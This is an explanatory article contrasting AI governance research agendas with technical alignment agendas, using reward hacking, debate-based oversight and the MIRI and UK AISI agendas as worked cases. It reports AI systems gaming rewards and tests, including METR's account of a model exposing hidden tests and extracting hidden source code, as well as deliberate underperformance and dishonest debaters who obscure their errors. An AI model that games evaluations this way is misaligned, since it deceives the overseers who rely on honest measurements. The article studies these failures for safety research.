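# How AI governance research agendas differ from technical alignment agendas

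## What the two kinds of research agenda are

AI alignment is the technical work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. AI governance covers the norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use AI, and the study of them. People in both fields publish research agendas, which set out the problems or questions a field or team should work on, and why. Alignment agendas mostly list problems about how AI systems work, while governance agendas mostly list questions whose answers should help people decide what to do about those systems.

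Writers on alignment do not all agree on whose wishes count. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an early agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Four years later, Leike and colleagues asked how to create agents that act on the user's intentions, as Critch and Krueger (2020) recount in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, a survey of technical research directions. The difference matters for governance because a system that does what its user intends is aligned in the later sense even if the user intends harm, so somebody still has to decide who gets to use it. Soares and Fallenstein also warned that total control over a superintelligent system would give a few people unprecedented power, but they largely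 left the matter aside.

### One failure, two sets of questions

Suppose a company trains a model by reinforcement learning, using a program to score each of the model's attempts at a task. Training adjusts the model towards whatever earned a high score, or reward. Sometimes the model finds a way to score well without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of an imaginary office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for seeing no mess. The robot might switch off its own vision, or cover the mess with something it cannot see through. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward for collecting dirt, so it empties its container onto the floor and collects the same dirt again.

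An alignment researcher who sees this asks how to train the model differently. One way is to improve the reward, which for the vacuum cleaner means scoring how clean the floor is. Another is to change what else the model learns when it learns to cheat. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that models that learned to reward hack also became more misaligned on wider tests, unlike models that never learned to hack. Models trained with prompts that presented the hacking as compatible with good behavior scored about as well on the misalignment tests as models that had never hacked. Training a model on synthetic documents with the same message instilled the belief but did not protect the model in the same way. This is a familiar kind of laboratory work, in which researchers change the training and compare the results with those of an unchanged run.

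A governance researcher asks who may deploy such a model, and on what evidence. In a real case from the summer of 2026, METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup (METR, 2026). In one task, the model inserted code into its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Cheating on an evaluation involves the same trick as gaming a training reward, though the two are not quite the same thing.

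The cheating undermined METR's estimate of the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate (here 50%). METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted each cheat as a failure, more than 270 hours when it counted cheats as successes, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it excluded the cheating runs. It regarded none of these numbers as robust. METR still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but it based that judgement on other benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

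Thirteen days after METR's post, OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the report on testing and safeguards that accompanied the model's launch. OpenAI assessed the model under its own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, so it both set the standard and judged whether the model met it. The outside evaluators worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what they published. METR wrote that this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public should not take the exercise for robust formal oversight.

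A better training method would not settle whether that arrangement is good enough. It also would not settle whether a regulator should have the power to delay a launch, what an outside tester must be free to publish, or what to do with a measurement that moves from 11 hours to over 270 depending on how one counts the cheating. Barnard and Robertson, in *AI governance and strategy*, an online list of open questions, ask how to stop anyone gaming AI safety tests the way Volkswagen gamed emissions tests. Volkswagen's cheating was done by the company itself, and no change to a model's reward would have fixed that.

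### What an agenda does

A research agenda states an aim, sets out selected topics in some order, and is meant to recruit people to work on them. Agendas do some of these things much more thoroughly than others.

The aims differ in whether they concern the machine or the world around it. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to make it easier to design smarter-than-human systems that reliably pursue beneficial goals. In *AI Governance* (2018), an agenda from the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, Dafoe wanted global norms, policies and institutions that would best ensure the beneficial development and use of advanced AI.

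The agendas also differ in how they select topics. Soares and Fallenstein kept topics on which researchers could make progress immediately, on which few others were working, and which would help with aligned systems in particular rather than with intelligent systems in general. They left out program verification (proving mathematically that software meets its specification), which they thought crucial, because an active community was already studying it. They also preferred work that people could not safely hand over to AI systems later. Dafoe's criteria overlap with theirs. He told researchers to favor questions that are important, tractable and neglected, and that suit their own skills and interests. But he counted a question as more important if it directly informs urgent policy decisions, and Soares and Fallenstein had no similar criterion.

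Most agendas list problems but give newcomers little guidance on which to work on first. Russell and colleagues divided their topics into short-term and long-term. Amodei and colleagues sorted five problems by where in the design process things go wrong, without ranking them. Dafoe deliberately declined to rank. He thought that the community should do a vast range of work and that individuals should specialize, and his simplest rule of thumb was that people should start with the questions that interested them most. Critch and Krueger described 29 research directions but did not argue for any particular priority among them.

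Research agendas usually recruit openly. Soares and Fallenstein ended theirs with what they called a call to arms. MIRI's research page for the same agenda, later retitled *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, offers the open problems as a guide for researchers eager to start early. Dafoe meant his document to orient people new to the field, and warned them that getting up to speed could take several months. An organization with money can go further and hire people. When the AI company Anthropic launched its Anthropic Institute, it advertised for analysts to pull together the institute's research agenda.

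### Dafoe's distinction and his three clusters

Dafoe contrasted AI governance with "AI safety", a broader term than alignment that also covers more ordinary accidents. He wrote that both fields aim to help humanity develop beneficial AI. Safety researchers focus on the technical questions of how to build it, while governance researchers focus on the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. Governance researchers try to make it more likely that the people who build and use advanced AI have the goals, incentives, time, training, resources and organizational home they need to do it well.

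The safety researcher studies the model that games its reward, while the governance researcher studies the company. The governance researcher might ask whether the company's engineers had time to fix the fault before the launch date and whether anyone had a reason to keep quiet about it.

Dafoe then divided governance research into three clusters, and explained them by comparison with planning a new city.

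- **Technical landscape.** Researchers here study what is technically possible, when, and at what cost. For the city, this means trends in the price and strength of steel. For the model, it means asking how much more it costs to train one that does not cheat, and whether an outsider could tell the difference.
- **AI politics.** This is the study of what firms, governments, publics and researchers want, and how their interests collide. The city has its developers, residents and businesses. The model has a maker that may fear a rival's launch more than it fears a flaw in its own product.
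- **Ideal governance.** Here researchers ask what people would build if they could cooperate. City planners draw up master plans, with infrastructure, laws and norms to match. In the case of the model, somebody has to work out which body should decide on release and what evidence it should demand.

The comparison is helpful but can mislead on one point. Unlike a city planner, who takes the price of steel as given, AI firms and governments can affect the technology itself, because a race between them can leave less time for safety work. Dafoe himself wrote that politics and the technical landscape shape each other. He also put a section on AI safety inside his technical landscape cluster, since nobody can design rules for safe systems without some idea of what it would take to build them and whether outsiders could recognize them. His distinction therefore separates two subjects of study better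 than it separates two groups of researchers. Some work, such as building tests that a regulator could use, belongs to both subjects, and the researchers who do it now call it technical AI governance.

### History up to 2024

MIRI released its technical agenda on 23 December 2014 (*Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). It later renamed the agenda after "agent foundations", the theory of how an idealized agent should reason and decide. Critch and Krueger credit the agenda with introducing the concept of alignment for AI systems.

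The Future of Life Institute's research priorities followed in 2015 and still combined both kinds of agenda. The document, which Russell and colleagues wrote with input from attendees of a conference that year, begins with the labor market, including which jobs machines will take over, in what order, and what will happen to wages. It then covers liability for self-driving cars, as well as autonomous weapons and privacy, before turning to computer science. More than 8,000 people signed the accompanying open letter.

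"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) dealt only with the technical side. Amodei and colleagues, most of them at Google Brain and OpenAI, wrote that they strongly supported work on privacy, fairness, economics and policy, but they limited the paper to accidents. They also moved away from MIRI's call for theory about superintelligent agents, because they wanted problems in current machine learning that were ready for experiments.

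Dafoe's agenda, which he first drafted in July 2017 and published in August 2018, did the same for governance. He wrote that leaders of governments and firms were asking for policy guidance while scholars were paying almost no attention. Two years later, Critch and Krueger partly returned to a joint agenda. They observed that most earlier technical agendas did not address AI systems that serve several parties with different interests, and they proposed technical work on such systems, including ones that answer to a committee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) matched three of the 2016 problems with real-world cases to look for aspects of the risk that the existing frameworks did not adequately address.

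### The agendas of 2025 and 2026

MIRI and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, published new agendas in 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic (2026) published the questions that its institute would study, and in July it added *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026), on how to prepare society for AI's economic effects. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) appeared the same month, with participants from Meta, ByteDance, the UN Development Programme and many other organizations. Company researchers have been writing agendas since at least 2016. More recently, a company that builds AI systems has also begun issuing agendas about their effects on society under its own name.

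| Year | Issuer | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares and Fallenstein, MIRI | Technical report |
| 2015 | Russell and colleagues, with the Future of Life Institute | Magazine article, with an open letter |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues, Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley | Research paper |
| 2018 | Dafoe, Centre for the Governance of AI | Institute report |
| 2020 | Critch and Krueger, Berkeley and Mila | Long report |
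| Undated | Barnard and Robertson | Forum post |
| May 2026 | Anthropic, for its institute | Web page |
| July 2026 | Anthropic, for its research fund | Web page |
| July 2026 | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Consensus document |

### Limits of the comparison

Most of these agendas come from people whose main concern is extreme risk. Dafoe wrote in his preface that his agenda was for scholars, policymakers and philanthropists who prioritize extreme stakes, though he added that this focus did not imply that extreme dangers were likely or the most important ones. Critch and Krueger confined themselves to human extinction. Barnard and Robertson chose questions for their bearing on existential risk and on longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Amodei and colleagues are a partial exception, arguing that "one need not invoke these extreme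 scenarios to productively discuss accidents."

These authors also know each other's work well. Dafoe thanked Soares, Olah and Amodei for their help, and Critch and Krueger thanked Soares and Dafoe. Because they largely belong to the same circle, differences between their agendas are less likely to come from disagreement about how dangerous AI is. But comparing only their agendas leaves out much governance research on civil rights, labor and accountability, by people who may not think about extinction at all. The 2015 priorities give some idea of that wider field, with their questions about whether automation will widen inequality along lines of race, class and gender. So does Anthropic's fund, which commits $200 million to research on economic effects.

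Agendas are also limited as evidence because they show what their writers want done, and researchers may then do something else. Soares and Fallenstein allowed for this when they called for work on superintelligence alignment whether or not it followed their path. Critch and Krueger expected researchers to pursue many of their 29 directions for reasons unrelated to existential safety, so activity in those areas would not show that anyone had followed the agenda. Some agendas also partly describe work already under way. According to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, the 2016 problems came out of a survey of 170 papers. To find out what either field did, one would have to examine its papers, hiring and grants.

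## Problems to solve and questions to answer

An open problem is a stated task with a test of success that does not depend on who asks. A question is decision-relevant if at least one possible answer would change what a named decision-maker does. The decision-maker can be any person or body with power to act on the answer, such as a legislator, regulator, company board or funder.

A mathematician trying to prove that a certain training method never rewards a false answer has an open problem, because a colleague who dislikes the method can still check her proof line by line and has to accept it if every line holds. A minister deciding whether to require a license for large training runs might ask a researcher how likely such runs are to produce a dangerous model. This question is decision-relevant if the minister would sign the bill at a probability of 20% but not at 1%. If she has promised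 the bill to her party and will sign it regardless, the question may still be interesting, but it is not decision-relevant because no answer will change what she does.

### Question marks are a poor guide

Both alignment and governance agendas can word their items as tasks or as questions. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*, the page on which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tells alignment researchers what it will fund, opens with two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt such actions in the first place. In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) described most of its 24 years of work as addressing a single question: how could one build AI systems far smarter than humans without causing an extinction-grade catastrophe?

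These are requests for a method. Anyone who proposes a way to train a model still has to show that the training works. Governance researchers sometimes list research questions that aren't phrased as questions. For example, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), an agenda from MIRI's Technical Governance Team, includes "Security for algorithmic secrets" in its table of the most important research questions.

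A better way to tell open problems from decision-relevant questions is by what ends the work. Work on an open problem ends when somebody produces a method or proof that passes the test, or proves that nothing can pass it. Being 80% sure of a theorem is not enough. Work on a decision-relevant question ends when the decision-maker has a belief good enough to act on. How good it must be depends on the stakes, the deadline and the alternatives, and one can sometimes quantify what more certainty would be worth. A regulator who is 80% sure and has to rule by Friday may be right to stop there.

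### The AI Security Institute's alignment agenda

UK AISI's Alignment Team published its agenda in May 2025. The team works on AI systems that might act harmfully on their own, outside human control. UK AISI wrote that no known technical safeguard is reliable for systems beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly what people can. The team planned to take a promising approach to alignment, write out the argument that would show it to be safe, find the gaps in that argument, and then pay people in other disciplines to fill them.

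The team began with the aim of training honest AI systems. A dishonest system could hide information that people need to keep it safe, whereas people could ask an honest one whether a proposed action might cause harm. An honest system could also help with other alignment research without secretly sabotaging it. The team added that honesty is easier to be precise about than most other aspects of alignment.

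The next step was a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The team wrote only a sketch, leaving gaps where nobody yet had the evidence. It hoped to base part of the argument on what it called asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training process will meet its specification given enough resources, such as training time, good human data and a large enough neural network. The team reasoned that experiments on today's models may reveal too little about future ones, and that a full mathematical proof that a particular system is safe may be too hard.

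The sketch was about debate, a method of scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check). Two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If telling the truth is the best way to win, this should train the systems to be truthful.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system, the coder, that writes a large change to a piece of software while another, the reviewer, looks for flaws. The reviewer claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing through it step by step. The reviewer then disputes what a library of existing code does in one of those steps. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version from the one documented.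 The judge now only has to check a version number instead of reading the whole program.

This works as long as the honest debater can find the faulty step. Barnes reported in 2020 that debaters in experiments had run into what researchers now call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know that the conclusion is wrong, and so be certain that there is a mistake, but be unable to find it. For example, a coder might split "this program works" into a thousand claims about its parts, so that neither the coder nor the reviewer could locate the fault and the reviewer would have no error to show the judge.

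The team found that the dishonest debater can build the argument in polynomial time, which grows as a fixed power of the problem's size, but the honest one may need exponential time to refute it. For a problem of size 100, a debater whose work grows with the square of the size needs 10,000 steps, while one whose work doubles with each unit of size needs about 10³⁰.

A developer who wanted to rely on debate would have to defend four claims. For each claim, the table lists a way it could fail and a piece of work from the agenda that might help.

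| Claim | How it could fail | Work the team proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the systems to play the debate game well | A model avoids trying certain moves during training, so training never reinforces them ("exploration hacking") | Train a model to do this on purpose, then look for ways to prevent it |
| The game rewards correct answers if the systems play it well enough | Obfuscated arguments, or judges who make the same mistake every time | Design a debate that still works when judges are wrong on some unknown set of questions |
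| The system will behave similarly once people are using it | Real use differs from training | Keep training the system while it is in use |
| Correct answers most of the time are enough for safety | A single dishonest answer does great harm | Average over many outputs, so that no one response decides anything |

The fourth claim is harder to defend than it looks. Learning theory, the mathematics of what a program can learn from data, usually gives a success rate of 1 − ε, where ε is a small error rate, and treats the errors as random. A model that gets one answer in 10,000 wrong at random may be tolerable for many purposes, but a sufficiently advanced model might be able to control which answer it gets wrong.

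Many of the resulting subproblems make sense to people who have never worked on alignment, and the team invited complexity theorists, game theorists and cognitive scientists to take them up. It claimed that most of the subproblems are "parallelizable and modular", meaning that researchers can understand each one without the full safety case and solve it without waiting for the others. Its example was finding inputs that would make a model behave badly. Researchers who study the inside of models can work on this directly, without decoding a whole network, while those who work on debate can assume that someone will solve it and work on their own part. The team thought that ten times as many theorists could work on alignment without running out of existing problems.

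The claim holds better for doing the work than for its value. Someone working alone can prove a theorem about debate, but the theorem only makes a system safer if other people deal with the remaining problems, such as exploration hacking and bad judges. The team acknowledged this when it wrote that the most useful research depends on what others are doing. Some of its members have since put more weight on working together. In 2026 they helped found Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment research, and argued for putting many lines of work in one organization because ideas from different areas need to mix. They wrote that if separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, there will be very few exchanges.

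### What has been solved since

The clearest progress has been on obfuscated arguments. When the agenda came out, the team was still working on a new form of debate meant to get around them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published it the following month and revised the paper in July 2026.

In the new version, Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, only has to say how probable each one is. Alice then picks a subclaim and argues that Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. Bob no longer has to find the flaw in Alice's argument. If it contains a mistake that neither of them can locate, he can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she cannot reliably identify an unreasonable estimate.

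Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved two results about this game, under certain assumptions about how the problem breaks down into parts. The first, called completeness, is that an honest Alice can always win if she has a suitable way of dividing up her claim. The second, called soundness, is that an honest Bob, using about as much computation as a dishonest Alice, can win against her on average.

To count as suitable, Alice's argument has to be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims have little effect on the conclusion. Suppose she needs all 100 of her subclaims to be true, and they are. If Bob gives each one a probability of 99% and treats them as independent, the probability of the conclusion falls to about 37%, and it is hard for Alice to show that 99% was an unfair estimate. If she only needs most of the 100 to be true, the same estimates barely lower the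 probability of the conclusion. Some correct answers may have no stable argument that Alice can find in reasonable time, and the protocol rejects those along with the false ones. This makes the method less useful, but it does not let a dishonest Alice win.

The first version of the main theorem was wrong because its definition of stability used the probability of one subclaim given others instead of the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Chen, Li and Xun, three university researchers now listed among the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. Anyone with the right training could check the proof, as an open problem should allow, and British government officials' approval would not have made it correct.

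Researchers can also close a problem by showing that it has no solution. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) extends one such impossibility result to debate. Researchers had hoped that a debater could convince the judge that evidence for a claim exists without revealing it. In the paper's idealized setting, a debate in which the honest opponent has limited computing power offers no more than an exchange with a single prover, so the known limits on single provers apply to debate too. This settles the question within that setting, though secrecy was not one of the gaps on the Alignment Team's list.

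This progress bears mainly on the second of the four claims. The team had listed separate experiments to test whether debate works with human participants or current AI systems, and whether instability is a problem in practice. A proof about the game also does not show that training will lead real systems to play it well. Resolution's founders wrote that such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for neural networks, and that they do not intend to prove them there. They hope to bring practice as close as they can to conditions under which the theorems would hold.

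### The MIRI governance agenda

Barnett and Scher's agenda, also published in May 2025, contains about 400 research questions. The Alignment Team started from a technical method and asked what would have to be true for it to work, whereas Barnett and Scher started from four ways countries might respond to advanced AI and asked what people would need to know in each case.

In the scenario they favor, "Off Switch and Halt," governments build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development anywhere in the world, and might then impose a global halt that could last decades. Researchers would need to work out how to persuade different countries to build the off switch, and which computing hardware the inspectors would have to monitor after a halt. In the second scenario, a "US National Project," the American government races to build advanced AI and to control its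 development everywhere. Researchers would need to work out, among other things, how to measure the American lead and how the people running the project would realize that their strategy had become too dangerous.

"Light-Touch" is close to the present arrangement, with companies in charge and governments mostly not intervening. For this scenario, Barnett and Scher asked how much of companies' activity governments should be able to see, and how developers can stop spies from stealing their models. In "Threat of Sabotage," great powers hold back each other's AI projects by threatening to wreck them. Researchers would want to know which methods of sabotage would work and whether using them would lead to something worse.

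Barnett and Scher rated the level of each main risk in the four scenarios. They used "lock-in" to mean the world getting stuck with harmful values or conditions, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
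| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Much of the agenda depends on the ratings, which are their own judgements. They called every scenario except the halt reckless and dangerous. Someone who thinks companies will probably align their systems would rate loss of control lower, and might see little reason to study how to enforce a decades-long halt. The Alignment Team also took a risk when it chose debate, but a theorem about debate stays true even if that choice turns out badly. An answer about how to run a halt is much less useful if no government ever considers one.

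Who does the work also matters more in governance research. Barnett and Scher marked some items as best suited to people inside the American government and others as best suited to AI developers, presumably because outsiders lack the information or the authority. They marked other items as topics for the future, and some as too vague to be projects yet. Many of the rest are factual questions. For example, anyone with good data can chart the cost of running AI models, and their opinion of a halt won't change the result. The cost is on the list because it affects which policies are practical, and a rough figure may be enough to judge that.

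One question marked as especially important is how to measure America's lead over China in AI. An answer might be that the best American systems are three to nine months ahead of the best Chinese ones on tasks that matter for military power and AI research, along with an explanation of how to measure this. Officials running a national project could use the answer to decide whether they have time to pause and fix a safety problem.

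Many people could dispute that answer. AI researchers could say that the tests measure the wrong skills. Intelligence officers could have secret information that contradicts the answer, and Chinese developers would have reasons to hide their best systems or exaggerate them. Officials whose budgets depend on the race might prefer a particular number. MIRI's *Summary* of the agenda adds that models may deliberately underperform on tests, and that capabilities may improve faster than anyone can write new tests. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol span a wide range, which suggests that such measurements can be unreliable even when the company cooperates. A poor measurement might still be good enough. If every method puts the lead at under a year and the safety work would take five years, the officials do not need to know whether the lead is four months or eight.

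Another question, raised by Barnett and Scher, is whether security at the leading AI projects will be at the level the sabotage scenario requires. It has to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but weak enough for rival governments to see what is going on and interfere. An answer would be an estimate of who could break into each project. A government could use it to decide whether to rely on deterrence or push for a treaty. The companies' own security staff might dispute the estimate. Foreign agencies that had already broken in might too, but probably not in public. The estimate could also go out of date quickly. Rivals can watch each other fairly easily now because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips, but Barnett and Scher warned that this could change.

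### MIRI's change of direction

MIRI has now published well-known agendas of both kinds, but this may reflect its own history rather than a general move from problems to questions. Yudkowsky and two others founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, assuming that a more intelligent system would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was wrong, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. From 2013 it concentrated on agent foundations, the theory behind its 2014 agenda, and in 2017 it moved most of its effort to a more engineering-heavy program. By December 2020 Nate Soares, who then ran the institute, had concluded that the new program had "largely failed."

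MIRI (2024) gave two reasons for its shift to policy work. It had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a fall 2023 poll, its researchers' median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. MIRI had also become more hopeful about politics. Yudkowsky's article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most-read page on *TIME* magazine's website for a week, and Senator Schumer opened a forum on AI by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still considered policy work very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than anything else.

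*April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024) announced MIRI's new governance team, which then had two members. A few months later, the Agent Foundations team left MIRI to continue as independent researchers. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, no longer expected this kind of work to yield significant results soon enough.

Not everyone agreed with the change. A note attached to MIRI's strategy document argued that research was what the institute did best, and that it should shift towards technical work that supports regulation, such as safety standards. A reader of the later announcement wondered why anyone who wanted a pause would drop the research that the pause was supposed to make time for. A MIRI staff member replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders had too little hope for agent foundations to keep supporting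 it. The staff member personally thought it was good, on balance, that the work existed.

That exchange shows that MIRI never gave up on the technical problem. It came to think that the field would not solve it before somebody built a dangerous system, so it started asking how governments could buy more time. Whether or not that judgement is right, an organization that disagreed with it would have no reason to follow MIRI into governance research.

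Other people and organizations have moved between the two fields, in both directions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. That year Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of debate, started work at the UK institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he recalls thinking he was setting technical safety research aside to advise on policy. At the time he believed most of the safety work he would have wanted to do was best done inside an AI company, a view he later called a bad take. He has since left to run the research at Resolution, though he writes that this is an especially good time for technical people to work in government.

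The funding does not suggest a retreat from technical work either. UK AISI launched a global fund of over £15 million for alignment research in *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025), and Resolution's founders later described it as a £30 million project. The founders hope to raise $100 million to $150 million to begin with. By comparison, the middle of MIRI's budget projections for 2026 was $8 million. Some of these figures are only hopes, and a few cases cannot establish what the field is doing. But they count against the idea that alignment researchers are giving up on their problems and turning to governance.

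### Two hard cases

The question "How difficult is alignment?" concerns more than alignment researchers. Barnett and Scher wrote that alignment is hard, that nobody knows exactly how hard, and that it may take decades. Irving similarly says in the interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment* that the AI companies' plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence that they will. He expects a sharp change once models become more intelligent than people, because people will no longer be able to tell whether a model's work is good. Success with today's models might therefore be weak evidence about later ones.

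No one has stated a test that would settle how difficult alignment is, so the question is not an open problem. It may be relevant to a decision, but only once someone specifies which decision. For example, a legislator considering a halt to AI development that could last decades probably needs to know the difficulty of alignment more than anything else. If alignment is easy, the halt would delay the benefits of AI for very little gain.

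But the legislator's evidence will come partly from open problems. Resolution's founders said they would try to make alignment work but also look for obstacles that show how difficult it is. They chose to stay outside the AI companies partly so that they could speak out forcefully about the obstacles if they found nothing else. A proof that one method fails would be a complete mathematical result and would give the legislator a reason to worry, but it couldn't settle her question, because another method might still work. Obfuscated arguments looked like a serious obstacle to debate in 2020, but five years later Brown-Cohen and colleagues had found a way around part of it.

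The other hard case is a treaty clause that needs a way to check whether countries comply, such as a ban on training a model on more than a certain number of advanced chips. MIRI (2025) asked what engineers could do next towards tamper-proof monitoring of chip use, and exactly which legislation would require such monitoring.

Research on verifying an AI treaty is difficult to classify as governance or technical research because it combines an open engineering problem with questions that negotiators must answer. Engineers could give a monitored chip to a hostile team for a month and see whether the team manages to run forbidden training without setting off an alarm. The result would not depend on what anyone thought of the treaty. But negotiators first have to decide whether a month is long enough, how often the alarm may fail, and how much the device may reveal about a country's other computing.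 A government that fears spying will answer these questions differently from one that fears cheating. Once the negotiators have settled the requirements, the engineers have a problem with a clear test, and the result helps the negotiators decide whether to sign.

The same is true of the debate safety case, whose fourth claim is that answering correctly most of the time is enough for safety. Even if a mathematician proves that a system errs less than once in a million answers, a regulator or a company still has to decide whether that rate is acceptable in a hospital or a weapons laboratory. The Alignment Team's technical agenda therefore contains a decision-relevant question as well.

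### Vague problems and governance solutions

A governance researcher could object that the definitions make alignment look better than it is. People in governance also make things that work or fail, such as emergency plans and treaties, and some of the best-known problems in alignment are too vague for anyone to say what a solution would look like.

The Alignment Team admitted that many items on its list were not yet concrete enough to work on. One was to find a formal definition of honesty, even though the team had chosen honesty partly because it is easy to be precise about. The debate method aims at correct answers, and the team had no agreed way to define honesty separately from correctness. Until someone supplies a definition, there is no way to test a solution, so the task does not count as an open problem. Resolution's founders suggested that choosing good definitions may be the hardest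 part of mathematics, in which case much of the work in alignment comes before there is an open problem. Barnett and Scher likewise wrote that many of the questions in their own agenda were still one or two steps away from a well-defined project.

The definitions therefore sort individual items, and neither field consists entirely of one kind. The fields still differ in how people make a vague item more exact. One reader of the Alignment Team's agenda doubted that anyone could formalize systematic human error, because in a detailed enough model all error is systematic. The team replied that it would assume judges are wrong on some unknown fraction ε of questions. It would then look for a form of debate that detects when errors on that fraction could reverse the outcome and then reports uncertainty. This still requires a large assumption about people, but mathematicians can now try to prove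 that such a form of debate exists.

MIRI's governance team made its questions more specific by getting closer to the people who would act on the answers. It began with broad questions, such as whether anyone could monitor the relevant computing power. By late 2025 it was asking what politicians could do immediately, given different amounts of political will, and it wanted to give them "shovel-ready packages." It had also helped draft a treaty and then an international agreement to halt the race to superintelligence.

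A draft treaty is a solution, and parts of it can be tested. Lawyers can check whether the clauses contradict one another, and engineers can try to cheat the monitoring. But a treaty that passes these checks still fails if the countries with the most chips refuse to sign it. The drafters can only estimate what those governments would accept, and they may have to revise that estimate after an election or an accident.

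## When an answer is worth having

Answering one question can improve a decision far more than answering another, even when both are relevant. Decision analysts measure this improvement as the value of information, which is the expected payoff of deciding after learning the answer minus the expected payoff of deciding now. An expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities.

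Engineers and business analysts have used the idea since the 1960s. Howard and Matheson reprinted some of their early papers on it in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). In one from 1968, Matheson wrote that people usually decide how much analysis to do by intuition and budget. He proposed treating an analysis like any other purchase and judging it by how much it improves the decision.

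### A regulator and an audit

This example and its numbers are fictional. A regulator can require AI companies to hire outside auditors. She thinks there is a 40% chance that audits work, meaning they would catch dangerous models before release. If she requires audits and they work, the public gains 100 points. If she requires them and they don't work, the companies waste money and the public feels safer than it is, for a loss of 40 points. If she doesn't require them, nothing changes, which counts as 0 points.

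If she decides now, requiring audits has an expected payoff of 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 40 = 16. This is better than 0, so she should require them.

Now suppose that she can first find out for certain whether audits work. If they do, which has a 40% chance, she requires them and gains 100 points. If they don't, she leaves the companies alone and loses nothing. Her expected payoff rises from 16 to 40 points, so the perfect answer is worth 24 points. All of that gain comes from avoiding useless audits that she would otherwise have required.

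Real studies are sometimes wrong. Suppose that a study reaches the right conclusion 80% of the time, whether or not audits work, and that she requires audits only if the result is favorable. On average, she gains 0.4 × 0.8 × 100 = 32 points from rightly requiring audits and loses 0.6 × 0.2 × 40 = 4.8 from wrongly requiring them. Her expected payoff is 27.2 points, which is 11.2 more than without the study. The study is therefore worth less than half as much as a perfect answer.

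She may also ignore the study. If she acts on research one time in four, the study is worth only 2.8 points.

Finally, suppose she starts out 90% confident that audits work. Deciding now is worth 86 points and deciding with certainty is worth 90, so even a perfect answer adds only 4. The study that is right 80% of the time adds nothing, because she would require audits whatever it found. After an unfavorable result she would still put the chance that they work at about 69%, and requiring them is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 29%.

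| Her starting belief that audits work | What she can learn first | Payoff of deciding now | Payoff of deciding afterwards | Worth of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | The truth | 16 | 40 | 24 |
| 40% | A study that is right 80% of the time | 16 | 27.2 | 11.2 |
| 40% | The same study, heeded one time in four | 16 | 18.8 | 2.8 |
| 90% | The truth | 86 | 90 | 4 |
| 90% | A study that is right 80% of the time | 86 | 86 | 0 |

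A researcher who wants to help this regulator should therefore find out what she already believes. A perfect answer is worth the most to her, about 29 points, if her initial belief is at 29%, where both choices look equally good.

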